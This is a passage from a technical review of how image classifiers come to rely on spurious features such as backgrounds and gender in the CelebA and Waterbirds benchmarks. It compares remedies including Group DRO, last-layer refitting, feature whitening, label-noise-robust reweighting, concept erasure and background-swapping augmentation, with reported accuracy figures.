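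*Even Small Correlation and Diversity Shifts Pose Dataset-Bias Issues* (Bissoto, Barata and colleagues, 2023) compared the effects of familiar and unfamiliar colours. The researchers built nine two-label tasks from ImageNet photographs and put a coloured square at the edge of every training picture, covering about 8% of it. The square is more like the strip of background in a CelebA crop than the full scenes of Waterbirds are. One colour went with each label in 52% to 80% of the pictures. They tested each network with the colours paired as in training, with the same colours paired differently, with unseen colours, and with no squares.

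When the training colours reappeared, performance depended strongly on how biased the training set had been. On a log-odds scale, the slope of performance against training bias was 1.17 in size when the colours kept their pairing with the objects and 1.22 when the pairing changed, but only 0.14 for unseen colours and 0.13 for pictures without squares. The damage therefore came almost entirely from correlation shift, and the networks had learned the objects as well as the colours. Even the weakest links between colour and object in the training set affected the networks.

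The two-feature model predicts worse results on unseen backdrops. If every backdrop in the new domain has an average brightness of 2, far brighter than in training, the term 4*x_b* outweighs the core feature and the classifier predicts +1 for almost everyone. A linear rule extrapolates in this way, but a neural network may hardly respond to a colour it has never seen. Unseen backdrops may therefore still reduce accuracy, depending on how the network behaves outside its training data.

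### Why validation images do not reveal the problem

Researchers usually choose between classifiers by their accuracy on validation images, which they hold out from the training domain. In those images the background goes with the label just as it does in training. The two-feature model shows the consequence if the weight on the core feature is 1 and the weight on the background varies:

| Weight on the background | Validation accuracy | New domain, no link | New domain, reversed link |
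|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 1 | 96.3% | 81.4% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 98.3% | 76.0% | 24.0% |
| 4 | 98.7% | 67.3% | 9.0% |

Validation accuracy rises down the table, while accuracy in both new domains falls. More validation images would not help, because they would only make us more certain to choose the last row. *Accuracy on the wrong line* describes this negative relationship between accuracy in the original domain and accuracy in a new one, and finds that it can arise from noisy data combined with irrelevant features, as well as from shortcuts.

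Real networks show a similar conflict. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) varied the size of classifiers on two datasets while giving extra weight to small groups in training. Average test accuracy improved with size on both, so anyone choosing by that measure would have picked a large model. On CelebA, where the spurious feature was gender, worst-group error was 25.6% for the smallest network and above 60% for large ones that fitted the training data perfectly. On Waterbirds, where the spurious feature was the background, the lowest worst-group error was 26.6% for a small model and 42.4% for models that fitted the training data perfectly.

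Validation images from the training domain can help if they have labels for the spurious feature, because one can then compare groups, but CelebA has no background labels. Validation on images from the target domain would also expose the problem. Ye and colleagues use it for their CelebA test because they think ordinary validation may be improper under correlation shift, but the target domain is then no longer strictly unseen. A third option is to validate on a separate domain that resembles neither the training data nor the target, assuming that a classifier that does well there will also do well elsewhere. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, argue that a method for domain generalisation is incomplete unless it specifies how to select a model.

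### When the background always agrees with the label

In the two-feature model, the training data determine the best rule for the training domain, but that rule performs poorly in other domains. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, distinguish this conflict from a second problem, in which many rules fit the training domain equally well and the data do not determine which is better.

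The second problem appears when the noise is removed from the model. If *x_c* = *x_b* = *y* in every training picture, a classifier with weights *w_c* and *w_b* has the score (*w_c* + *w_b*)*y*. It classifies every training and validation picture correctly if *w_c* + *w_b* is positive, so a rule that uses only hair and a rule that uses only the backdrop are both 100% accurate. In a domain where the backdrop link is reversed, the score becomes (*w_c* − *w_b*)*y*, so the hair rule is still 100% accurate but the accuracy of the backdrop rule falls to 0%. The training set contains no blond person in front of the "wrong" backdrop, so no calculation on the data can favour the hair rule. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) explains more generally that ERM estimates error only on images from the training domain, so it leaves performance elsewhere undetermined.

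The rule a network learns then depends on something other than the data, such as its tendency to rely on easy cues or the random numbers used to start training. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet that differed only in those random numbers. Accuracy averaged 75.9% on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Ten networks that detect eye disease also differed more from one another on pictures from a type of camera absent from training than on the standard test pictures. Neither experiment changed the background, but both show that networks with near-identical validation scores can behave differently in a new domain.

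If the core feature is reliable, a few exceptions in the training domain are enough to tell the two rules apart by validation accuracy. If 5% of the noise-free pictures break the link between backdrop and label, the backdrop rule scores 95% on validation images and the hair rule scores 100%. But if the core feature is right only 84.1% of the time, as in the original model, the backdrop rule scores higher despite the same exceptions, and choosing by validation accuracy selects the wrong rule.

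## Can reweighting or editing a trained model remove the dependence?

Reweighting gives more influence to training images in which the spurious feature appears without its usual class. Editing removes the feature from the trained network's internal representation. Reweighting greatly raises worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, where the spurious feature is the background, and on CelebA's blond-hair task, where it is gender. Editing has brought smaller gains. Nearly all these methods need some images labelled for the spurious feature, and CelebA has no background labels.

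### Group DRO

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO, is the method that Sagawa and colleagues tested on both datasets. ERM minimises the average loss over all images, whereas Group DRO minimises the loss of whichever group has the highest:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{g}\ L_g(\theta)$$

Here *L_g* is the average loss on group *g*. Like worst-group accuracy, this maximum sets a limit for every possible mixture of the groups.

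Training on only the worst group at each step is unstable, since a different group may be worst at the next step. Sagawa and colleagues instead give each group a weight *q_g*, with the weights adding up to 1, and alternate between two updates. For all groups at once, they are

$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g\, e^{\eta_q L_g}}{\sum_{g'} q_{g'}\, e^{\eta_q L_{g'}}}, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta \sum_g q_g \nabla L_g(\theta)$$

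where η_q and η_θ are step sizes. The first update multiplies each weight by a number that grows exponentially with the group's loss, then rescales the weights. The second is an ordinary training step on the weighted loss.

Suppose the four groups of the blond-hair task start with equal weights, the loss is 1.5 on blond men and 0.2 on the other groups, and η_q is 0.01. If the losses stayed fixed, blond men would have 55% of the weight after 100 steps and 94% after 300. In practice, their loss falls as the network trains on them, so their weight stops growing. The method adds less than 5% to the running time of ordinary training, and the finished classifier does not need to be given an image's group.

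Group DRO fails on CelebA with ordinary training settings. A large network can fit every training image, including all the blond men, and the loss on every group is then close to zero. The group weights no longer matter, because any weighted average of losses near zero is also near zero. The network has memorised the blond men in the training set but still misclassifies most of those in the test set. Sagawa and colleagues prevented this with a much stronger penalty on the size of the weights (1,000 times the usual strength on CelebA and 10,000 times on Waterbirds) or by stopping training early. The table gives worst-group test accuracy:

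| Training settings | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, Group DRO | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 41.1% | 41.1% | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Strong weight penalty | 37.8% | 86.7% | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Early stopping | 25.0% | 88.3% | 6.7% | 86.0% |

The same restrictions make ERM worse. A network that can't fit everything must make some errors, and ERM makes them on the smallest group, where they hardly affect the average. Group DRO moves the errors to other groups. With the strong penalty, average accuracy on CelebA is 93.5% for group DRO and 95.8% for ERM.

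Small groups also lose more accuracy between training and test. To correct for this, Sagawa and colleagues added *C*/√*n_g* to each group's loss, where *n_g* is the group's size and *C* is a constant. On CelebA, the extra term is about seven times as large for blond men as for non-blond women. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds but only from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA.

Most of the benefit comes from training on the small groups more often. When Sagawa and colleagues tuned each method over a wider range of settings, worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 47.8% with ERM, 83.3% when the four groups were sampled equally often, and 88.9% with Group DRO. On Waterbirds, the figures were 63.7%, 88.0% and 91.4%.

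Group DRO remains a strong baseline in 2026. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that it reaches 89.3% worst-group accuracy and 92.6% average accuracy on CelebA, compared with 47.7% and 94.9% for ERM. Group DRO's main drawback is that all 162,770 training images need a label for the spurious feature.

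### Refitting only the last layer

Deep feature reweighting requires far fewer labels and almost no extra training. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) describe the method in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. All the layers of a network except the last turn an image *x* into a list of numbers φ(*x*), called features (2,048 of them in a ResNet-50), and the last layer computes the score *w* · φ(*x*) + *b*. The method trains the whole network with ERM, then discards *w* and *b* and fits new ones on a small set of images in which all groups are equally common, leaving the features unchanged.

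Kirichenko and colleagues build each balanced set from CelebA's validation images, keeping every image of the smallest group and drawing an equal number from each of the others. The smallest group is blond men, with 182 images, so the four groups together give 728. Because this is fewer than the number of features, they penalise the absolute size of the weights, which sets many of them to zero. They repeat the fit on ten random balanced sets and average the weights.

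On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 46.9% to 88.3%, and average accuracy fell from 95.3% to 91.3%. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, and average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. These results are close to those of Group DRO and required labels for the spurious feature only on the validation images.

The balanced images should be ones the network was not trained on. In the comparison by Jo and colleagues, refitting the last layer on training images gave only 80.7% accuracy on the worst group in CelebA. This is probably because the network has already fitted its training images almost perfectly, so their features make the minority groups look easier to classify than they are.

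Since the refit cannot create new features, its success means that the ERM network had already learned the core features but gave them too little weight. Kirichenko and colleagues also tested this directly on Waterbirds by placing the test birds on plain grey. The table shows the accuracy on the worst group for networks trained on different images:

| Training images | Test birds on land or water | Test birds on grey |
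|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches the bird in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background always matches the bird | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network trained on backgrounds that always matched the bird recognised birds on grey backgrounds about as well as the network trained on balanced backgrounds, but the background had too much influence on its final score. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the score for a Waterbirds image is roughly the score for the bird plus the score for the background, which helps explain why changing a single layer of weights is enough.

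In the last row of the table, a network trained only on birds against grey backgrounds was 20 points less accurate on the worst group when tested on real scenes, although it could not have learned to associate water with waterbirds. Such tests therefore need careful interpretation, because unfamiliar scenery can cause errors even without a spurious correlation in the training data.

The Waterbirds networks started from weights trained on ImageNet, which contains many birds, so they may have had useful bird features from the start. Kirichenko and colleagues found similar results without such pretraining, using images that pair a simple digit with a harder object. When the digit agreed with the label in 95% or 99% of the training images, the refit recovered the harder feature almost as well as a network trained on it alone. It did not do so when the digit was paired with a photograph of a car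 or truck and always agreed with the label. Refitting the last layer can't help much if the network has barely learned the core feature.

Kirichenko and colleagues tested natural backgrounds with ImageNet-9, a nine-class dataset that Xiao and colleagues built for background swaps. They took a ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet and fitted its last layer to the nine classes on 45,000 ordinary photographs. The model classified 92% of objects correctly on black backgrounds but only 86% on random backgrounds. Refitting the layer on images with random backgrounds improved both figures and raised accuracy on objects pasted onto paintings. When half the refitting images were ordinary photographs, accuracy on ordinary photographs fell only slightly. The gain on ImageNet-R, a collection of drawings, sculptures and other renditions, was small because its difficulty lies mostly in the style of the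 objects, not in their backgrounds.

This result is the most relevant to CelebA because the backgrounds are natural and the network was not trained on a planted cue. It suggests that refitting one layer on background-swapped portraits could reduce a CelebA classifier's dependence on the background. The swapped images would need no background labels, because pairing faces with random backgrounds breaks the correlation between background and class.

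More elaborate ways of fitting the last layer have added little on the blond-hair task. *HSFM* moves the features of a small set of training images until a last layer fitted to them does well on the validation images with the highest loss. It reports 89.2% accuracy on the worst group, against 88.3% for deep feature reweighting and 88.9% for Group DRO. The comparison is inexact because *HSFM* trains on a subset of CelebA with equal numbers of blond and non-blond people, while the two baseline figures match those the original papers report for the full training set.

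### Whitening the features

Deep feature reweighting still requires the spurious feature to be known. Holstege and colleagues propose a last-layer correction without this requirement, based on the tendency of a linear classifier to rely more on features that vary a lot.

On data that it can separate, such a classifier tends towards the smallest weights that give every image a margin of at least 1, as in the example of Puli and colleagues. A feature that varies over a wide range needs only a small weight for this, so it is cheap to use. If λ_k is the variance of the features along direction *k*, and *v_k* is the classifier's weight after rescaling that direction to a variance of 1, the quantity that training minimises is

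$$\sum_k \frac{v_k^2}{\lambda_k}$$

Under an L2 penalty on the weights, a classifier that uses a feature direction with a variance of 25 incurs one twenty-fifth of the penalty it would incur to get the same output variance from a direction with a variance of 1. Whitening removes this difference by rescaling the features so that every direction has the same variance and no two are correlated.

Holstege and colleagues study the artificial model in which the spurious feature is five times as large as the core feature and agrees with the label 90% of the time. They derive the weights that a whitened classifier approaches when the dataset is large and has even more noise features than images. With their noise settings, the core feature contributes about 0.97 to the average score and the spurious feature about 0.02. The size of the spurious feature no longer matters, because a larger one receives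 a proportionally smaller weight.

Reliability still matters. If the noise in both features has a variance of 1 instead of 0.01, the same formula gives contributions of about 0.40 and 0.24. The core feature alone then leaves the label uncertain, and whitening does not stop the classifier from using other evidence. The classifier could therefore still use a background cue that is informative in the training domain after whitening.

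Holstege and colleagues tested whitening on a ResNet-50 they had trained with ERM, giving the two labels equal total weight when they refitted the last layer. Whitening raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 13.5 points. On CelebA's blond-hair task, it also produced statistically significant gains in both worst-group accuracy and the average of the four groups' accuracies. Scaling each feature separately, which is simpler and more common, did 23.6 points worse than whitening on Waterbirds because it leaves the correlations between features in place. With a newer type of network, however, separate scaling did about as well as whitening on CelebA.

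Whitening improved the results of deep feature reweighting on Waterbirds but made no significant difference on CelebA. Holstege and colleagues attribute this to the refit, which had already moved the classifier away from the high-variance directions. With another refitting method, which gives more weight to validation images the network misclassifies, whitening lowered the average over CelebA's four groups by 0.8 points.

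Whitening needs no background labels, but it relies on the assumption that the spurious feature varies more than the core feature. This assumption is more plausible for "Smiling" than for blond hair, where whitening might reduce the influence of the hair as well as the background.

### Reweighting when some labels are wrong

Many reweighting methods treat a high loss as a sign that an image contradicts the spurious feature. Mislabelled images also have a high loss, so these methods can give them the most weight. Jo and colleagues weight each training image by how well it matches a set of reference images, without using the loss.

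Their method, POTER, takes its reference images from the validation set and gives most of the weight to the minority groups, such as blond men. It then solves an optimal transport problem, which asks for the cheapest way to move the training images' total weight onto the reference images. Moving weight between two images costs the squared distance between their features if they have the same label, and is forbidden otherwise. The solution assigns each training image a number *f_i*, which measures how much the total cost would rise if that image had slightly more weight. An image close to the reference images has a low *f_i*. Its training weight is

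$$w_i = \frac{e^{-f_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-f_j/\tau}}$$

where a smaller τ makes the weights more uneven. The network then trains once, by ERM with these weights.

On CelebA, images of blond men received on average 12.7 times their weight under equal weighting, images of blond women 2.4 times, images of non-blond women 0.93 times and images of non-blond men 0.35 times. Blond men make up 0.9% of the training images but received about 11% of the total weight.

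Jo and colleagues then flipped a random share of CelebA's training labels and measured worst-group accuracy. They compared POTER with Group DRO, with AFR, which refits the last layer with more weight on high-loss images, and with KNN-RAD, which first corrects labels that disagree with those of similar images:

| Labels flipped | AFR | Group DRO | KNN-RAD | POTER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.9% | 89.3% | 83.9% | 90.4% |
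| 10% | 69.4% | 66.9% | 80.0% | 87.6% |
| 20% | 67.7% | 59.5% | 78.1% | 82.8% |
| 30% | 58.8% | 54.8% | 70.2% | 78.2% |

Group DRO is so fragile here because the training set has far fewer blond men than non-blond men. Flipping 10% of the labels marks about 6,700 non-blond men as blond and leaves only about 1,250 correctly labelled blond men. If the groups follow the flipped labels, five out of six images in the blond men group are mislabelled, and Group DRO gives this group the most weight. POTER compares each of these images with real blond men from the validation set. A dark-haired man labelled blond lies far from them and receives little weight.

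The pattern was the same on Waterbirds, where the spurious feature is the background. With 30% of the labels flipped, POTER scored 85.3% on the worst group, compared with 52.2% for Group DRO. Jo and colleagues also flipped labels only in the minority groups. With 60% of blond men mislabelled, POTER still reached 84.8% on CelebA, while KNN-RAD fell to 63.7%, probably because most of the similar images it used were also mislabelled. POTER's robustness depends on correct labels for both hair colour and gender in the validation set.

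### How reliable are the CelebA scores?

CelebA's original labels contain errors. Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022), in *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, had two people independently label 1,000 of its images for all 40 attributes. The two agreed on at least 95% of the images for only 12 attributes. They disagreed about "Blond_Hair" on 101 images, "Smiling" on 141 and "Male" on 23. For high cheekbones, pointy noses and oval faces, their agreement was no better than chance.

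Wu and colleagues also found 5,068 pairs of CelebA images that show the same photograph of a face, sometimes with different brightness or editing. The "Blond_Hair" labels contradicted each other in 112 pairs, so about 7% of the images labelled blond in these pairs had a duplicate labelled not blond. The "Smiling" labels contradicted each other in 196 pairs and the "Male" labels in 12.

Even rare labelling errors matter for a group as small as blond men. If annotators had wrongly labelled 1% of the non-blond men in the training set as blond, those images would make up nearly half of the 1,387 "blond men". Errors in the gender label could have a similar effect. Wu and colleagues checked 500 images labelled "Male" and judged 4.2% of those labels wrong. At that rate, about 2,900 of the training images labelled "Male" show women. Women in CelebA are blond about twelve times as often as men, so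 if these women were typical, roughly 700 of them would be blond, which is also about half of the "blond men". This is a crude estimate from 21 errors, and women whom an annotator took for men may be blond less often than other women. Still, methods that give this group a large weight may be amplifying labelling mistakes.

The CelebA test set contains 180 blond men, so an accuracy of 89% on this group has a standard deviation of 2.3 points from sampling alone, and label errors add more noise. The worst-group scores of Group DRO, deep feature reweighting, *HSFM* and POTER on correctly trained CelebA models range from 88.3% to 90.4%, a difference of about four images if blond men are the worst group. The margins of error in the published tables are often smaller than the sampling noise, because they usually measure how much the score varies between training runs on the same 180 images. The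 gap of about 40 points between these methods and ERM is too large to be noise, but the ranking among them is very weak evidence of which works best.

### Projecting out a concept

Editing methods change the features themselves. Suppose a direction *v* of length 1 in the feature space encodes the background, so that *z* · *v* is high for one kind of background and low for another, where *z* is the feature vector of an image. Projection removes the part of *z* that lies along this direction:

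$$z' = z - (z \cdot v)\,v$$

Since *z′* · *v* is always 0, no linear layer on top of *z′* can use that direction.

It is difficult to find a direction that encodes only the background. A simple choice is the difference between the average features of images with water backgrounds and those with land backgrounds. In the Waterbirds training set, this difference partly reflects the type of bird, because waterbirds make up 85% of the images with water backgrounds and 2% of those with land backgrounds. If *b* is the change in the features when the background changes from land to water, *u* is the change when the bird changes from a landbird to a waterbird, and the two effects add, the difference in averages is about *b* + 0.84*u*. Projecting it out would therefore also damage the core feature, the bird.

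The calculation works much better on the validation set. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026), which tests the erasure of a background concept on Waterbirds, reports that bird and background agree in 50.04% of the validation images. Waterbirds make up 22% of the images on each background, so the bird's contribution cancels and the difference in averages is very nearly *b*. An edit therefore needs much the same kind of data as deep feature reweighting, which is images with background labels in which the background is unrelated to the class label.

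Removing one direction may also not be enough, because a network can encode a concept nonlinearly across several directions. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) addresses this by learning a projection that keeps only a chosen number of dimensions. Keeping fewer dimensions makes the concept harder to recover, but it also leaves less room for other information in the features, including hair colour.

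Some methods find the spurious concept without labelled images. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025) works with CLIP, a model trained to match images with text descriptions. It writes an image's features as a sum of concept vectors, Σ α_j C_j, sets the spurious concept's coefficient α_j to zero, and rebuilds the features from the rest. For Waterbirds, it identifies a background concept by checking which text descriptions match it best. If the descriptions share a background but name different birds, the concept is probably the background. Its CelebA experiment uses hair colour as the label and eyeglasses as the spurious feature, so it doesn't test gender or background.

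Deleting a concept can also break a classifier whose remaining weights were trained with that concept present. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) shows this on Waterbirds with models that first score an image for a list of named concepts and then predict the label from those scores. Deleting the weights of the background concepts from one of these models raised accuracy on landbirds over water by 39.7 points, but lowered accuracy on waterbirds by 23.2 points over land and 53.2 points over water. The same deletion turned a simpler linear version into a trivial predictor. Retraining both models on the bird concepts alone raised accuracy on the two hardest groups by 6 to 13 points and improved overall accuracy.

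The same could happen on the blond-hair task. Only 15% of the training images show blond people, so a classifier may need strong evidence before it predicts "blond". If part of that evidence came from the background, deleting it could push the scores of many blond people below the threshold. Anyone who removes a background direction should therefore refit the last layer, or at least the threshold, before testing the classifier.

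### Switching off features in CLIP

Sparse autoencoders, the kind of network behind ConceptScope, offer a finer tool than a single direction. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, trained them on each layer of CLIP's image model. An autoencoder approximates the 768 numbers that represent one patch of an image as

$$x \approx \sum_j f_j(x)\, n_j + b$$

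where *n_j* is the direction of feature *j* and *f_j*(*x*) is its strength, which is zero for most of the 49,152 features. To switch off a feature, the experimenters set its strength to zero and let the rest of the network run as usual.

They chose the features by comparing images with and without the spurious feature. They switched off feature *j* if its average strength was higher in the first set by more than a threshold τ:

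$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{with}}[f_j] > \mathbb{E}_{\text{without}}[f_j] + \tau$$

They tuned τ on validation images under two rules. Under the strict rule, they looked for the best overall and worst-group accuracy together. Under the relaxed rule, they let the other groups lose up to 4% in accuracy if the worst group gained. CLIP then classified each test image by comparing it with a short text description of each label, without any further training.

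The CelebA experiment reversed the usual task. The label was gender and the spurious feature was blond hair, so the method switched off features that respond to blondness. On the blond-hair task, those would be the core features. Waterbirds kept its usual form:

| Test | Before, worst group | Strict rule | Relaxed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA: gender, with blond hair as the spurious feature | 77.8% | 81.1% | 86.7% |
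| Waterbirds: bird type, with the background as the spurious feature | 22.4% | 24.6% | 36.6% |

Overall accuracy did not fall, and in the CelebA run with the relaxed rule it rose from 92.8% to 94.7%. Switching off random features changed almost nothing, so the selected features encoded something relevant to the spurious feature. Switching off the network's original neurons, chosen by the same rule, usually helped less than switching off autoencoder features, because a single neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things.

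The improvement for backgrounds is still small. Under the strict rule, 14 more of the 642 images are classified correctly, and even under the relaxed rule, nearly two-thirds of the worst group are misclassified. Deep feature reweighting reached 92.9% on Waterbirds, although it started from a network trained on the task. The reported gains are also the best results from up to 12 layers and several types of autoencoder, and picking the best favours lucky results.

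In one test, blondness was easiest to remove in layers 7 to 9. In the other, backgrounds were easiest to remove in layers 2 to 5. Joseph and colleagues suggest that diffuse features such as scenery become mixed with other features as an image passes through the network, so they are easier to separate in early layers. If that is right, a search for a background cue in a CelebA classifier should include earlier layers as well as the last.

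### Why balancing by gender can leave the background in place

All the CelebA results for reweighting use the four groups formed by hair colour and gender. Balancing these groups removes the correlation between hair colour and gender, but its effect on a background cue depends on where that cue comes from.

Suppose, as an invented example, that photographers put 80% of women and 30% of men in front of a bright backdrop, regardless of hair colour. Because 94% of the blond people in CelebA's training set are women, a bright backdrop would appear behind 77% of blond people and 56% of the others. If each hair-colour group were half women and half men, it would appear behind 55% of both. Balancing by gender removes the background cue here because the backdrop is correlated with hair colour only through gender.

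Now suppose instead that a bright backdrop appears behind 80% of blond people and 30% of the others, for men and women alike. Balancing the four groups leaves these shares unchanged, so a bright backdrop remains 2.7 times as common behind blond people. Balancing also makes the backdrop more useful for prediction. In the original training set, a rule that uses only the backdrop is right on 71% of the images, while always answering "not blond" is right on 85%. In the balanced set, the backdrop rule is right on 75% and a constant answer on only 50%.

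Worst-group accuracy would not expose the problem, since the backdrop rule is right for 70% of non-blond people and 80% of blond people of either gender. Group DRO does not solve it either, because it protects against any new mixture of the groups it trains on but not against a change of backdrops within a group. The hidden confounder that Serianni and colleagues suspect behind blond hair poses the same problem if it is linked to hair colour within each gender.

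The remedy is to define the groups by hair colour and background instead, or by all three features. The experimenter knows which images carry a planted cue, such as the watermark in the 2026 reproducibility study. For natural backgrounds, the experimenter could derive labels from the CelebAMask-HQ masks, for instance by sorting images by average background colour. If the masked images are spread evenly over the official split, about 2,900 of them are in the validation part, including about 450 blond people. With the invented shares above, the smallest of the four groups would have about 90 images, which is probably enough to refit a last layer.

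Adding gender would make eight groups, and the masked validation images would include only about 27 blond men, perhaps five in front of a dark backdrop. Correcting for both cues would therefore need an automatic way to separate people from backgrounds in the unmasked images. "Smiling" would be an easier test, because about half of CelebA's images show a smile and no combination of smile, gender and backdrop is likely to be that rare.

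## Can altering the training images remove the dependence?

Reweighting can only give more influence to existing images, and few or none of them may have a background that contradicts the label. Altering images can create such examples. On Waterbirds, where the spurious feature is the background, swapping backgrounds during training beats reweighting and still works when the training set has no such examples. The evidence on CelebA is weaker because the methods tried there vary the face, hide an attribute of the person or generate new portraits, and were tested on gender, blond hair or a planted watermark, not on natural backgrounds.

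### Swapping backgrounds during training

In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, Roder and Schweighofer turn the background swap from a test into a training method called AutoBackSwap. On Waterbirds it works as follows:

1. Find the bird. A person divides each of 287 training images into a grid of 16 by 16 patches and marks the patches that contain the bird, which took a little over four hours in all. A small network, the detector, learns from these images to mark the patches in all 4,795.
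2. Complete the background. An inpainting network, which fills missing parts of a picture with plausible content, paints over the hole where the bird was.
3. Recombine at random. The method takes a bird, rotates, rescales and shifts it, and pastes it onto a randomly chosen background. A classifier trains on these composites by ERM, with the bird's label.

The detector uses a strict threshold to cut out the bird, so that little of the old background comes with it. It uses a looser threshold to erase the bird from the original image, because the inpainting network might otherwise extend a leftover wing into a new bird.

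To choose a background, the method picks one of the two labels at random and then an image with that label. About 95% of the waterbirds and 5% of the landbirds in the training set have water behind them, so every bird has a ½(0.95 + 0.05) = 50% chance of being placed on water, whatever its own label. The method needs no background labels. If the training set has no waterbirds on land and no landbirds on water, the chance is still ½(1 + 0) = 50%.

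Roder and Schweighofer trained ResNet-50s on the full training set and on a version without the two minority groups (184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land). Worst-group accuracy on the test set was:

| Method | With the minority groups | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.9% | 33.4% |
| Deep feature reweighting (refitting the last layer) | 90.7% | 15.1% |
| Group DRO | 82.2% | 27.6% |
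| Older augmentation method with exact masks for all images | 85.7% | 79.1% |
| AutoBackSwap | 93.0% | 92.2% |

Deep feature reweighting does worse than ERM when the minority groups are missing. A balanced set then contains only the two majority groups, so the data used to refit the last layer has no exceptions to the link between bird and background.

General-purpose augmentation lowered ERM's worst-group accuracy from 33.4% to 15.9% when the minority groups were missing. The experiment combined blending pairs of images, pasting rectangles from one image into another and randomly changing colours, so it does not isolate the effect of the colour changes.

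Waterbirds is a favourable test for AutoBackSwap because its test images are also birds pasted onto scenes, so they look like the composites used in training. Roder and Schweighofer also tuned the settings partly by worst-group accuracy on validation images, which requires background labels for those images, although training does not need them.

Mask quality matters more than inpainting quality. Filling the hole with the average colour of the remaining background lowered worst-group accuracy by only about two points. Masks that included some background around the bird were almost as good as accurate ones, but accuracy dropped sharply with masks that missed parts of the bird and with grids of 8 by 8 or 4 by 4 patches. On generated images of vehicles in four kinds of surroundings, AutoBackSwap reached 87.2% worst-group accuracy with its learned detector and 90.1% with exact masks, compared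 with 9.5% for ERM.

### Using a general model without training

Roder and Schweighofer tested whether large pretrained models that can already recognise birds could classify the Waterbirds images directly. All three models they tested did worse on the worst group than an ordinary classifier trained on the full set, which scored 74.9%. CLIP, which matches images with text, scored 31.5%, and SAM 3, which outlines whatever object a text names, scored 38.0%. Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model that answers questions about pictures, scored 70.6% when prompted to ignore the background and much lower without that instruction.

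The label names may explain part of the failure. "Waterbird" and "landbird" contain the words "water" and "land", so a model that compares the image with the name can match the name to the background instead of the bird. The models did better on Spawrious, a set of generated pictures of four dog breeds against six backgrounds. CLIP's worst-group accuracy there was between 79.6% and 92.4%, higher than that of every trained method in three of the six versions of the task. Roder and Schweighofer attribute this to the many dog pictures in the models' training data and the lack of a strong link between breed and background. All three models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may ignore backgrounds more reliably.

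### Taking the masks from the classifier

AutoBackSwap needs someone to mark the foreground in a few hundred images. *Decompose-and-Compose* tries to avoid this by taking the masks from a classifier already trained with ERM. It computes an xGradCAM map for an image, hides the 20% of pixels with the lowest scores, then 40%, 60% and 80%, and records the loss each time. The loss stays low while only unimportant pixels are hidden and rises quickly once the important region is hidden too. The method keeps the pixels that remain at the bend in the loss curve.

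It then mixes pairs of images with different labels. It uses only the images with the lowest loss in each batch, partly because the map of a misclassified image may point to the wrong region and partly because such images mostly belong to the majority groups. If *m_i* is the mask for image *x_i*, equal to 1 on the kept pixels, and *m_j* is the mask for image *x_j*, the mixture is

$$\hat{x} = m_i \odot x_i + (1-m_i)\odot(1-m_j)\odot x_j + (1-m_i)\odot m_j\, b$$

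The first term is the important region of *x_i*, the second is the area around the important region of *x_j*, and the third fills the gaps with the average colour *b* of the batch. The mixture takes the label of *x_i*. For example, combining a waterbird on a lake with a landbird in a forest produces a waterbird in a forest, which belongs to a minority group. The method then retrains the last layer on both the original images and the mixtures.

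All this assumes that the region the classifier finds important is the core feature, but in Dominoes it is usually the digit. The method therefore has a setting that inverts all the masks. It trains once with the original masks and once with the inverted ones, and keeps whichever version does better on the worst group of the validation images. Choosing the setting requires group labels for those images:

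| Dataset and spurious feature | Original masks | Inverted masks |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, background | 88.4% | 22.6% |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs), surrounding objects | 79% | 45% |
| Dominoes, digit | 19.6% | 89.2% |
| CelebA blond-hair task, gender | 84.6% | 83.9% |

The choice is clear on three of the datasets but makes almost no difference on CelebA, where the 0.7-point gap amounts to about one image among the 182 blond men in the validation set. *Decompose-and-Compose* suggests that the classifier's map covers only part of the hair, so the inverted mask still contains some of it.

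In the blond-hair task, the core feature is the hair, so the mixing has to vary everything else, which is mostly the face. Mixing a blond woman with a dark-haired man should put her hair around his face and label the result "blond", as a substitute for a picture of a blond man. This also changes the pixels behind the person, so the experiment treats the face as "background" and cannot separate its effect from that of the actual background. If the mixture includes some of the man's dark hair, the label is also misleading.

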